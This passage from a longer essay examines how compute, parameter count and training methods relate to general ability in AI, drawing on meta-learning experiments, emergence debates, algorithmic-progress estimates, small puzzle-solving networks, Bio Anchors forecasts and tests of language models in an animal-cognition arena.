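A network that plays only Hex can't show whether handling a wider range of tasks also takes more compute. Results from language models suggest that it does. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, and in OpenAI's tests larger models gained more from such examples than smaller ones. But GPT-3 was trained on so much text that it may often have recognised a task from its training instead of learning it from the examples.

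Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, removed most of this doubt by inventing the tasks:

1. They took a collection of handwritten digits, mixed up the pixels by a random formula and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 7. Each formula and shuffle made a new task.
2. They showed a network a series of images from one task and asked it to label each one. It saw the right label only after it had guessed.
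3. They trained it in this way on many tasks.
4. They tested it on tasks it had never seen, with its parameters fixed, so that it could learn only from the examples in front of it.

Networks trained on a small number of tasks memorised them. Networks trained on more tasks used the examples they were given to identify which familiar task they faced. Only networks that were large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks could learn unfamiliar ones. This ability also carried over to different material. A network trained only on digits learned to label scrambled pictures of clothes as well as one trained on clothes. After 99 examples, it labelled about 62% of the clothes correctly, but only 19% of small colour photographs, where guessing gets 10%.

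Small and large networks had the same design and training, but only the large ones became general, which is the best evidence that generality depends on size. More compute changed the method the networks used to solve the problem, as well as how well they solved it.

The result is weaker evidence about what a general system needs once somebody knows how to build it. The network may have needed its scale because it had to discover a general learning method with very little help. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, is a general learning method that people have already written by hand, in a few lines of code. When Kirsch and colleagues gave it the same 99 examples, it reached 70% on digits and 51% on clothes. Another system, whose designers had built in some of the structure a learner needs, reached 79% and 68%, beating the large network on both.

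Kirsch and colleagues also compared several kinds of network and found that the number of parameters mattered less than the size of the working memory, where a network stores what it has learned from the examples so far. An older design with a small working memory scored only 25% on digits. A small AGI might therefore need few parameters but a large working memory.

### Sudden jumps

If generality appears at a certain size, developers might not predict it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Because emergent abilities exist, further scaling may widen the range of what models can do.

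Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps are a mirage produced by the way researchers keep score. Suppose a problem has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task takes many steps and researchers count only fully correct answers, a model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 99% will seem to acquire the ability suddenly. If researchers gave credit for each correct step, the scores would rise steadily instead.

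Scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies may acquire an ability while others don't, with few in between. Averaging over many copies gives a gradual curve, even though individual copies jump.

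Even when a sudden jump in measured ability comes from how a test is scored, it may matter in practice. A computer program with one wrong step in ten usually doesn't run, so a person who needs working programs would notice little improvement until the model was nearly perfect.

The retrieval result is the most relevant to the minimum size of a general intelligence, because it is a true limit and not an effect of scoring. But it applies to one task at one difficulty, so it suggests a long series of small thresholds. There would be a single threshold for general intelligence only if every general mind needed some ability that small networks can't have. Learning from examples is a plausible candidate, but the experiment by Kirsch and colleagues shows a threshold for discovering that ability, and the short hand-written methods suggest that the threshold for having it is much lower.

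### One number for general ability

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines the results of nearly 40 tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. The calculation estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty together, so a good score on a hard test counts for more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. The scores are meaningful only for comparing models, so none of them corresponds to the ability of an animal such as a cat.

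Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which must be true for a single score to make sense. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different fields, nearly as high as the 0.79 between tests from the same field. Both are far higher than the average correlation of 0.185 between pairs of animal abilities. Some of the correlation between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. As with animals, a strong general factor doesn't show that any one system is general.

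The index lets researchers compare ability with compute over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the index's method, reports that estimated capability rises by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in training compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one general scaling law fits about 100 public models if it allows for some model families using compute more efficiently than others.

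The newest models are the hardest to place on a curve of ability against compute. Epoch AI staff say they have much less information about compute for models whose developers keep the details secret, especially recent ones. Evidence linking the two therefore comes disproportionately from older and more open models.

### GPT-5 and where the gains come from

OpenAI used to train each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. (This counts only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research rose.)

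This happened because developers changed how they used compute. They first train a language model on a huge amount of text, which is called pre-training, and then improve it with further training. Until recently, pre-training used about 100 times as much compute as the later training. In late 2024, developers found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering, and that using extra compute for this worked very well. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could use reasoning training to get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. By this rough estimate, reasoning training reduces the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of ten.

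The second stage of training can't keep growing faster than the first for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase its compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the total, two such increases would bring it to about as much compute as pre-training. After that, further improvement would again require a larger training run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. That fits the forecast, but calculating the compute used would also require knowing how long the chips ran.

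Better methods have also reduced the compute needed for a given ability, but how much they have contributed to progress is disputed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the best models improved mainly because their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and that better methods contributed only modestly. Better methods mattered most for weaker models, reducing the compute needed to reach a modest ability by a factor of up to 8,000. Developers have used these savings to give smaller models abilities that previously required larger ones.

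*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether method and compute are separate causes. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, and the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both help more as compute grows. A developer with little compute would have gained much less from them, so the average rate of progress overstates what better methods have done for small systems. This is hard to reconcile with the 8,000-fold saving for weaker models. Perhaps many of those models were weak only by recent standards and still used far more compute than the networks of 2017.

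Ability also rises with the compute a model uses to answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about ten times as much of this compute as one that writes 1,000. Users can often set a model's effort level. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads a widely used index of test results at its highest setting, but ties with its rivals at 62 at the next setting down. The trained model is the same at both settings, so a system's level depends on how much compute it uses to answer as well as how much went into its training, as it did for Jones's Hex players.

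However, more thinking does not make up for a weaker model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, and beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and cost depends on prices as well as compute. But if the figures are roughly right, a few months of better training mattered more than a large difference in spending on each answer.

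Recent progress cannot be cleanly divided among size, better methods, reinforcement learning and longer answers, because some of these depend on others. Reinforcement learning teaches models to make good use of longer answers, so each would contribute much less without the other, and some of the better methods help only in large models.

### How far compute still predicts level

For a single method, compute predicts ability level very well, as the Hex and video-game experiments show. It also predicts broad progress over several years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

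Training compute is a poor way to rank models from the same year. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while some that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought its own GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

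A high score on tests does not guarantee the same level at work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study from November 2026 in which its staff gave six models real tasks from their jobs. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

The gains from better methods can be large compared with the differences in compute between animals. A human brain has perhaps 50 to 170 times the running compute of a cat's. Within a single generation of models, reasoning training had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and a few years of better methods cut the compute needed for modest abilities by a factor of up to 8,000. Both figures are for training compute, so they don't translate directly into running compute, and they may not apply to every ability. But they make it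 risky to infer a machine's level from its compute alone. A machine with a cat's compute and a very good method could be more capable than one with a human's compute and a method a few years older.

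## How much ability fits in a small model?

Better methods have given smaller models many abilities that only large ones used to have. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks this could go much further. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said that most of what a large language model holds is memory, and that the model might reason better without that memory. He wants to keep the "cognitive core", a model that has lost most of its facts but still has its methods of solving problems. He guesses that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a billion-parameter model, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

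Karpathy argues that a network trained to predict internet text acquires two unrelated things, facts and general procedures such as learning from examples in a prompt. He thinks most of the network's size is used for memory because the text is so poor. A random page from a training set is more likely to be stock tickers and rubbish than a newspaper article, and compressing all that text takes a very large network. Developers could train a much smaller network if they used an intelligent model to select the text that teaches thinking.

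Karpathy also thinks memorisation hinders language models. A model can recite a meaningless string of characters after one or two passes, which no person can do. He considers this human weakness an advantage because it forces people to look for patterns. He ran into the problem while writing nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot. AI coding assistants kept trying to replace his routine for coordinating eight chips with the standard one, apparently because they had memorised the usual code too well.

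Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters isn't based on a calculation. Patel thought it was too high, pointing out that models had become about a hundred times smaller in two years while getting better, and asked why the core shouldn't shrink to millions of parameters. Karpathy replied that "it should take at least a billion knobs to do something interesting", but conceded that it might be a little smaller. His only argument for a lower limit was that the core needs some basic knowledge, because a mind that looks everything up can't think in its head.

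Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from knowledge so neatly. People learn ways of reasoning from concrete cases, and a network may need to remember those cases to reuse them. A chess player who forgot every game she had studied might lose her judgement too. Small networks may also lack room for broad concepts. Goedecke cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such concepts, deleting trivia may not make enough room for them.

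### What a billion parameters can hold

How much background knowledge a core could keep depends on how much each parameter can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) put it at about 3.6 bits for models of the GPT type. For a billion parameters, that gives:

- 2 × 10^9 bits, or 250 megabytes, at 2 bits each
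- 3.6 × 10^9 bits, or 450 megabytes, at 3.6 bits each

This is two to four times the 10^9 bits that Turing thought were enough for the imitation game. Byrnes's estimate for Kim Peek implies a third of a megabyte per book, so that much storage would hold the text of 750 to 1,350 books. But the 10 gigabytes that Byrnes first estimated for a whole brain would take 22 to 40 billion parameters.

A real model would hold less, because it also needs capacity for grammar and reasoning, and because filling a network takes a lot of repetition. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

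Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. This fits Karpathy's idea that a poor memory forces a learner to look for patterns. It also suggests that, given the same text, a small network might begin to generalise sooner than a large one, though the patterns it learns might not be as good.

Nobody seems to have found a way to fit more facts into a small model. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't deduce, such as the year a particular museum opened. Even if a model can guess that the museum opened in the last 500 years, it still needs about 9 bits to store the exact year. The questions range from well-known facts to extremely obscure ones. In the hardest group, the model has to name a little-cited computer scientist's field and a real piece of their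 work.

Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of knowledge questions answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose with later release dates by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. If the number of parameters needed for knowledge had fallen as fast as the number needed for reasoning apparently has, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

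Bojie Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the link with model size look stronger than it is. This filtering seems less likely to hide a tenfold difference in the trend over time.

Goedecke's objection is therefore strongest if reasoning depends on a great many obscure facts, since a billion parameters may have room for the common ones. Goedecke himself reports that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, while a more recent Gemma model with 3 billion scored about 65%. So a small model can now hold a fair amount of commonly taught knowledge, even if it lacks more obscure facts.

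Looking things up also takes memory, because a model has to hold whatever it reads in working memory. Patel calculated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters stores 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token it read in training. When it runs, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. A 10,000-token document would fill 3.2 gigabytes, more than all the parameters of Karpathy's core. A smaller model would need less per token, but a core that constantly looked things up would still need far more memory than its parameter count suggests.

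### How fast models shrink

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability a model packs into each parameter. They call this its density:

Density = N_ref / N

N is the model's number of parameters. N_ref is the number that a reference design would need to get the same test scores. They worked it out in three steps:

1. They trained small reference networks of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve relating size to loss on the test answers.
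2. They used stronger public models to fit a curve relating loss to test scores, because the small networks did little better than guessing.
3. For each model they wanted to rate, they started from its score and followed the two curves backwards to a size.

The highest density (ability relative to parameter count) among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months, as measured on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model about four months after Mistral's release.

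The reference networks are assumed to train on a trillion tokens, so a model can score as denser just because it trained on more text. This probably explains little of the trend. Under the corrected scaling formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens reaches the same loss as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion, so ten times the text raises its density by only about half.

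In some cases, the size needed for a given level of ability has fallen faster. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. According to the data in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the 1.2-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 reached the same band of scores a year later on an independent index that averages ten tests. It was 338 times smaller, whereas the densing law predicts a factor of about 12 over a year. A commenter who examined the data could not explain EXAONE's result. Other small models have caught up in a similar way, but more slowly. An Epoch AI analysis from August 2025 found that one high-end gaming card could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier.

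If the densing law continued, Karpathy's core would arrive much sooner than he expects. In 2025 he put the best models at about a trillion parameters. Getting from there to a billion takes a thousandfold reduction, or about ten halvings, which at 3.3 months each comes to 33 months. A billion-parameter model would therefore match the best models of late 2025 by the middle of 2028. This assumes that:

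- the trend, which comes from fairly small open models, also applies to the largest ones
- ability means what the five tests measure, and obscure facts don't count
- there is no minimum size anywhere near a billion parameters

The third assumption has to fail eventually. After 66 months the same calculation gives a model with a million parameters, and after ten years it gives one with eleven. Eleven numbers can't hold a language, so the trend must stop somewhere, but the fitted line doesn't show where. The trend is evidence that the large models of 2023 to 2025 used their parameters wastefully, but it can't show that a billion parameters are enough for general intelligence.

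It may also overstate progress. Developers may tune newer models to popular tests, and newer models more often reason at length before they answer, which uses more compute at run time in place of more parameters. Goedecke observes that small models have overtaken GPT-3.5, which people once said would be transformative if it ran on a phone, yet most small models are still toys or minor parts of larger systems. He thinks this is because people compare them with the best model they can get, so they expect more as the best models improve.

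### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

Two networks from 2025 are far smaller than Karpathy's core. Both work on Chollet's ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder one.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters and was not trained on internet text. Sapient reported that it solved 40% of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, tried it on hidden puzzles, and it solved 32% of those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A few months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize measured 40%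 and 6%. The model scored higher than some language models of the time that had thousands of times as many parameters.

Both networks save parameters by reusing them. The Tiny Recursive Model has only two layers, which it runs repeatedly to improve a draft of its answer. It therefore needs little memory but does more calculation than its size suggests.

ARC Prize examined why the larger network succeeded and found that the "hierarchical" design in its name mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in its place. Repeatedly refining the answer helped a great deal, particularly during training. So did training on altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated or the colours swapped.

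The most important finding for the small-AGI question is that most of the network's ability came from studying each test puzzle's own examples, and little from anything it had learned about puzzles in general. Its training included example grids from the puzzles it would later have to solve, and it needed each puzzle's own label to apply the right rule. When ARC Prize trained it only on the puzzles in the test, it still scored 31% on the public set, down from 41%. Solving a new puzzle requires training the network again. The large networks of Kirsch and colleagues, by contrast, learned unfamiliar tasks from examples without any change to their parameters.

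Jolicoeur-Martineau used nearly the same method for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, but trained a separate network for each. One could still argue that the general part is the whole procedure, including the training, and that this procedure is small. But a person had to choose the design to suit the problem. A version without attention, the component that lets a transformer relate distant parts of its input, solved 87% of very hard Sudokus and none of the mazes. With attention, it solved 75% of the Sudokus and 85% of the mazes. All three problems are also grids with exact answers. At best, this is the kind of small system that can learn several things but can hold only one at a time.

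### What it costs to create a small model

Karpathy thinks that almost every small model is made by distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a small "student". Ordinary training shows a model only the word that came next in the text. If a sentence ends "the cat sat on the sofa", the model isn't rewarded for giving "chair" a high probability. A teacher supplies a probability for every possible word, perhaps 40% for "mat", 20% for "sofa", 15% for "chair" and almost nothing for "Tuesday", so the student learns much more from each sentence.

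Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This saves training compute only for someone who already has the teacher. Anyone else has to train both models, which takes 103% of the teacher's training compute.

Distillation doesn't always make good use of the student's parameters, since Xiao and colleagues found that shrunken copies usually have a lower density than the models they came from. But the teachers keep improving, and Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. He thinks that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself and the correct balance between model size and amount of training text, have probably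 reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018.

Byrnes checks this against Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the program to the chips and 8× from better training text. These are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, but they show that a large fall in cost doesn't require a large improvement in how networks learn.

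Several groups have estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls, and their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the best models of each period, excluding distilled ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) used small training runs to combine published training recipes from different years with public text collections from different years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* switched individual improvements on and off in small networks, then extrapolated to large ones.

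| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small networks, 2012–2023 | at most about 1.5× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small networks, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Extrapolated to large networks, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Best models, without distilled ones | 6× (range 1 to 50) |
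| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the estimates. MIRI's higher figure is a weighted average and its lower one is a median, both taken over score levels where the yearly saving ranged from 2× to 30,000×. MIRI forecast a saving of 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2× and 200×. A critic who thought the method unreliable still forecast a fall of about 13× at one high score, so the two sides disagreed less than their argument suggested.

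The 6× estimate is also fragile. It assumes that a model's capability is k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability. With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the reduction is 5.9×. But k comes from three families of Llama models, whose separate values range from 0.12 to 0.20, and using one family at a time gives estimates from 4× to 20×.

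The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a large model has reached it. It should be higher than the others, because developers who are catching up can distil an existing model and already know that the goal is possible.

The low compute savings found for small networks are the most relevant to a small AGI, and two quite different experiments agree on them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older kind of network to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, it estimates that all the improvements up to 2023 together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend level for notable models that year, but by a factor of less than 100 at small scales. Epoch AI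 objects that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP while the paper extrapolates as far as 10^23, but the result for small networks doesn't depend on that extrapolation.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that some improvements help large models but do nothing for small ones, or even make them worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a better algorithm raises ability only with enough training compute to use it, so someone with a small computer would gain nothing from it.

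Better training text is the exception, and it supports Karpathy's view. In the September 2026 experiment, improvements in text between 2019 and 2025 saved a factor of 12, while improvements in training recipes saved a factor of 3.7. This is probably because a small network has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, whereas a large network can learn what is useful even when much of the text is poor. The experiment used fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and did not include training text written by other models.

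"Small scale" in these experiments means little training compute, but a model with few parameters can be trained with a lot of compute. A billion-parameter model that reads ten trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 500 times as much as one trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The small models that do surprisingly well tend to have been trained this way, to have learned from a large teacher model, or both, so producing them took a lot of compute even though they are small to store and run.

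This doesn't rule out a small AGI. A student that acquired its teacher's general intelligence would be generally intelligent, however much compute the teacher took to train. The scores can't show whether that has happened, since a student may copy its teacher's answers to familiar kinds of problem without copying its ability to learn new ones. Even a success would reverse the order that the small-AGI view expects. On that view, people build a general system at the level of a crow and then add compute until it reaches the level of a human. With distillation, a large general system has to exist before a small one can be copied from it.

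## Do AI systems fall on a range from animal to human?

If compute sets the level of a general system, AI should have surpassed bees, cats and ravens on its way towards human level as computers became more powerful. Several writers have used this idea to predict when AI would reach these levels, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

The 2021 story in the discussion *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near* gave the earliest forecasts. In the story, a network with 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in a human brain, appears in 2022, and the first AGI, with a quadrillion parameters, appears in 2023. In late 2025, Karpathy put the best models at about a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the size forecast for 2022.

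A reader explained at the time why the dates were too early. A network 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 would also need a training run about 100 times as long, so it would take 100,000 times the compute. A network with a quadrillion parameters would take about a million times the compute. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train, so training that network would cost trillions. Even if better chips and methods cut this by a factor of 1,000, somebody would have had to spend around $10 billion by 2023. GPT-4, the leading model of that year, used only about 70 times GPT-3's compute.

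The story's author thought its weakest point was the step from predicting the world to acting in it. A network that can work out which conditions lead to a result still has to choose where to search, put its actions in order and deal with how the world responds to them.

By a looser definition, AGI came early. *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* makes this case and predicts that ChatGPT would beat people, on average, at imitating someone from another culture. This doesn't support the story's reasoning, because ChatGPT ran on a network far smaller than the story's estimate of what AGI needed.

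### Hardware on time, minds not

Predictions about hardware alone have done better. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his own changed:

- In the early 1970s he compared switching in brains and computers and arrived at 10^12 operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years.
- In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030.
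- In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead and got 10^14, which he expected in a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

His third estimate put the computing requirement ten times higher than his second, but the date hardly changed because the price of computing had fallen tenfold, faster than he expected.

The RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 and falls only 17% short of Moravec's figure of 10^14. The hardware Moravec predicted therefore arrived roughly on time, or a little early. If his figure is right, people still lack the method. McCarthy, his adviser, told him in the 1970s that the method was missing, joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

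The 2022 argument for a common scaling trend was based on lifetime compute instead. It put AI at the level of a honeybee between 2012 and 2016, a raven between 2016 and 2024, and a human between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

The argument's best candidate for a raven-level system was VPT, an OpenAI system from 2022 that plays the building game Minecraft. VPT learned from 70,000 hours (about eight years) of video of people playing, then practised by trial and error until it could make diamond tools. Training took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, as much computation as a raven's brain does in two and a half lifetimes. In the argument, VPT ranked somewhere between a cat and a raven, with the caveat that copying people was a kind of cheating.

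That placement is hard to judge, because a raven probably couldn't learn to make diamond tools in Minecraft without a lot of help, and VPT can't do anything a raven does outside Minecraft. A commenter who doubted that AI had reached animal level proposed testing networks against a cat's vision, with an allowance for the cat's flexibility. The argument's author replied that the comparison was about roughly equal capability and economic value, and that an artificial bee might come after AGI because nobody has a commercial reason to build one. The point about incentives is sensible, but accepting it also rules out most of the evidence that could count against the raven forecast.

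The forecast for human-level AI is easier to check. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the argument's figure for a human lifetime. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, three years before the predicted period began. The argument's author later called it a "proto-AGI" with more breadth than any one person, but worse than human experts at carrying things out.

So human-level training compute did not produce a human-level system. The figure for the human brain could be too low, or GPT-4's training could have used compute less efficiently than a brain does. The second explanation is consistent with the 2022 argument, which applies only to efficient learners and in which compute sets an upper limit on ability. But defenders can give that explanation whenever a network has more compute than an animal and is less capable. Without a separate measure of efficiency, the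 theory rules out only a system that does more than its compute allows.

### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to turn brain estimates into a date is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. The blog post *Biological Anchors* summarises its method, which works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much training compute a neural network that does as much computation would need with today's methods.
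3. Reduce that amount year by year as methods improve.
4. Find the year in which somebody could afford it.

The second step depends on how far ahead the system must plan, so Cotra calculated it for tasks of several lengths. She also included other anchors, such as all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done during evolution. A weighted average of the results gave a date in the 2050s. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considered her method the best available way to estimate when AI would transform the world.

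By February 2026 the date looked much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a reassessment published that month, finds that Cotra was about right on the growth in spending and the falling price of chips, but badly wrong on methods. She expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%. She and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected "effective" compute, which combines growth in compute with better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's version of the model predicts AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

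The error came largely from a single study of image classifiers. It measured how quickly the compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen, and such an easy target leaves less room for improvement than the frontier does. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

The estimate of the brain's computation has little effect on the model's date. The date barely changes if one discards every anchor except the most plausible, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days. There were about twelve orders of magnitude to cross, so getting the brain's computation wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred shifts the date less than an error in the yearly growth rate. So far, the corrected model has succeeded only in agreeing with other forecasts, since 2030 hasn't come yet.

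*Open Thread 422* reports a more awkward objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra assumed that AI's methods were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have little to do with the AI of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If he is right, Cotra's model had no real measurement of how far existing methods are from the brain's, which is what the small-AGI view depends on most.

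*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the reassessment is too generous to Bio Anchors. It attributes the recent speed-up to models using more compute when they answer, and guesses that GPT-5 is less than about ten times bigger than GPT-4. The reassessment treats the speed-up as a bend in the trend that is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

### Language models in an animal laboratory

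A more direct way to place AI between animals and humans is to give it tests designed for animals. Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory in which a player steers a ball-shaped body around a walled arena, collecting green and yellow balls and avoiding red ones. Its 900 tasks are divided into ten levels. In the first, the player only has to get a ball. The eighth tests whether the player knows that a hidden ball still exists, and the tenth requires using tools.

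*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena on 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already done. At each turn the language model received a picture and wrote a short script, such as "turn 45 degrees, go forward 10". It received no new picture until the script had finished.

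The models completed some tasks on the first two levels and very few on later ones. The children did better on every level. None of the models beat the ten best entrants to a 2019 competition. Those entrants were much simpler systems that had trained in the arena, though not on these tasks. Showing the models a worked example with pictures made no clear difference.

Some of the failures probably came from poor steering. A model that turned halfway round in one go couldn't see a ball it had turned past, and models often lined up on a ball, just missed it and had to come back. They also had at most 30 scripts per task, while the children could adjust their course continuously. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns against treating such results as evidence that an ability is missing. Researchers who study animals have made this mistake. Some experiments obscured dogs' ability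 to keep track of hidden objects, and it took several independent measures to suggest that dogs have it.

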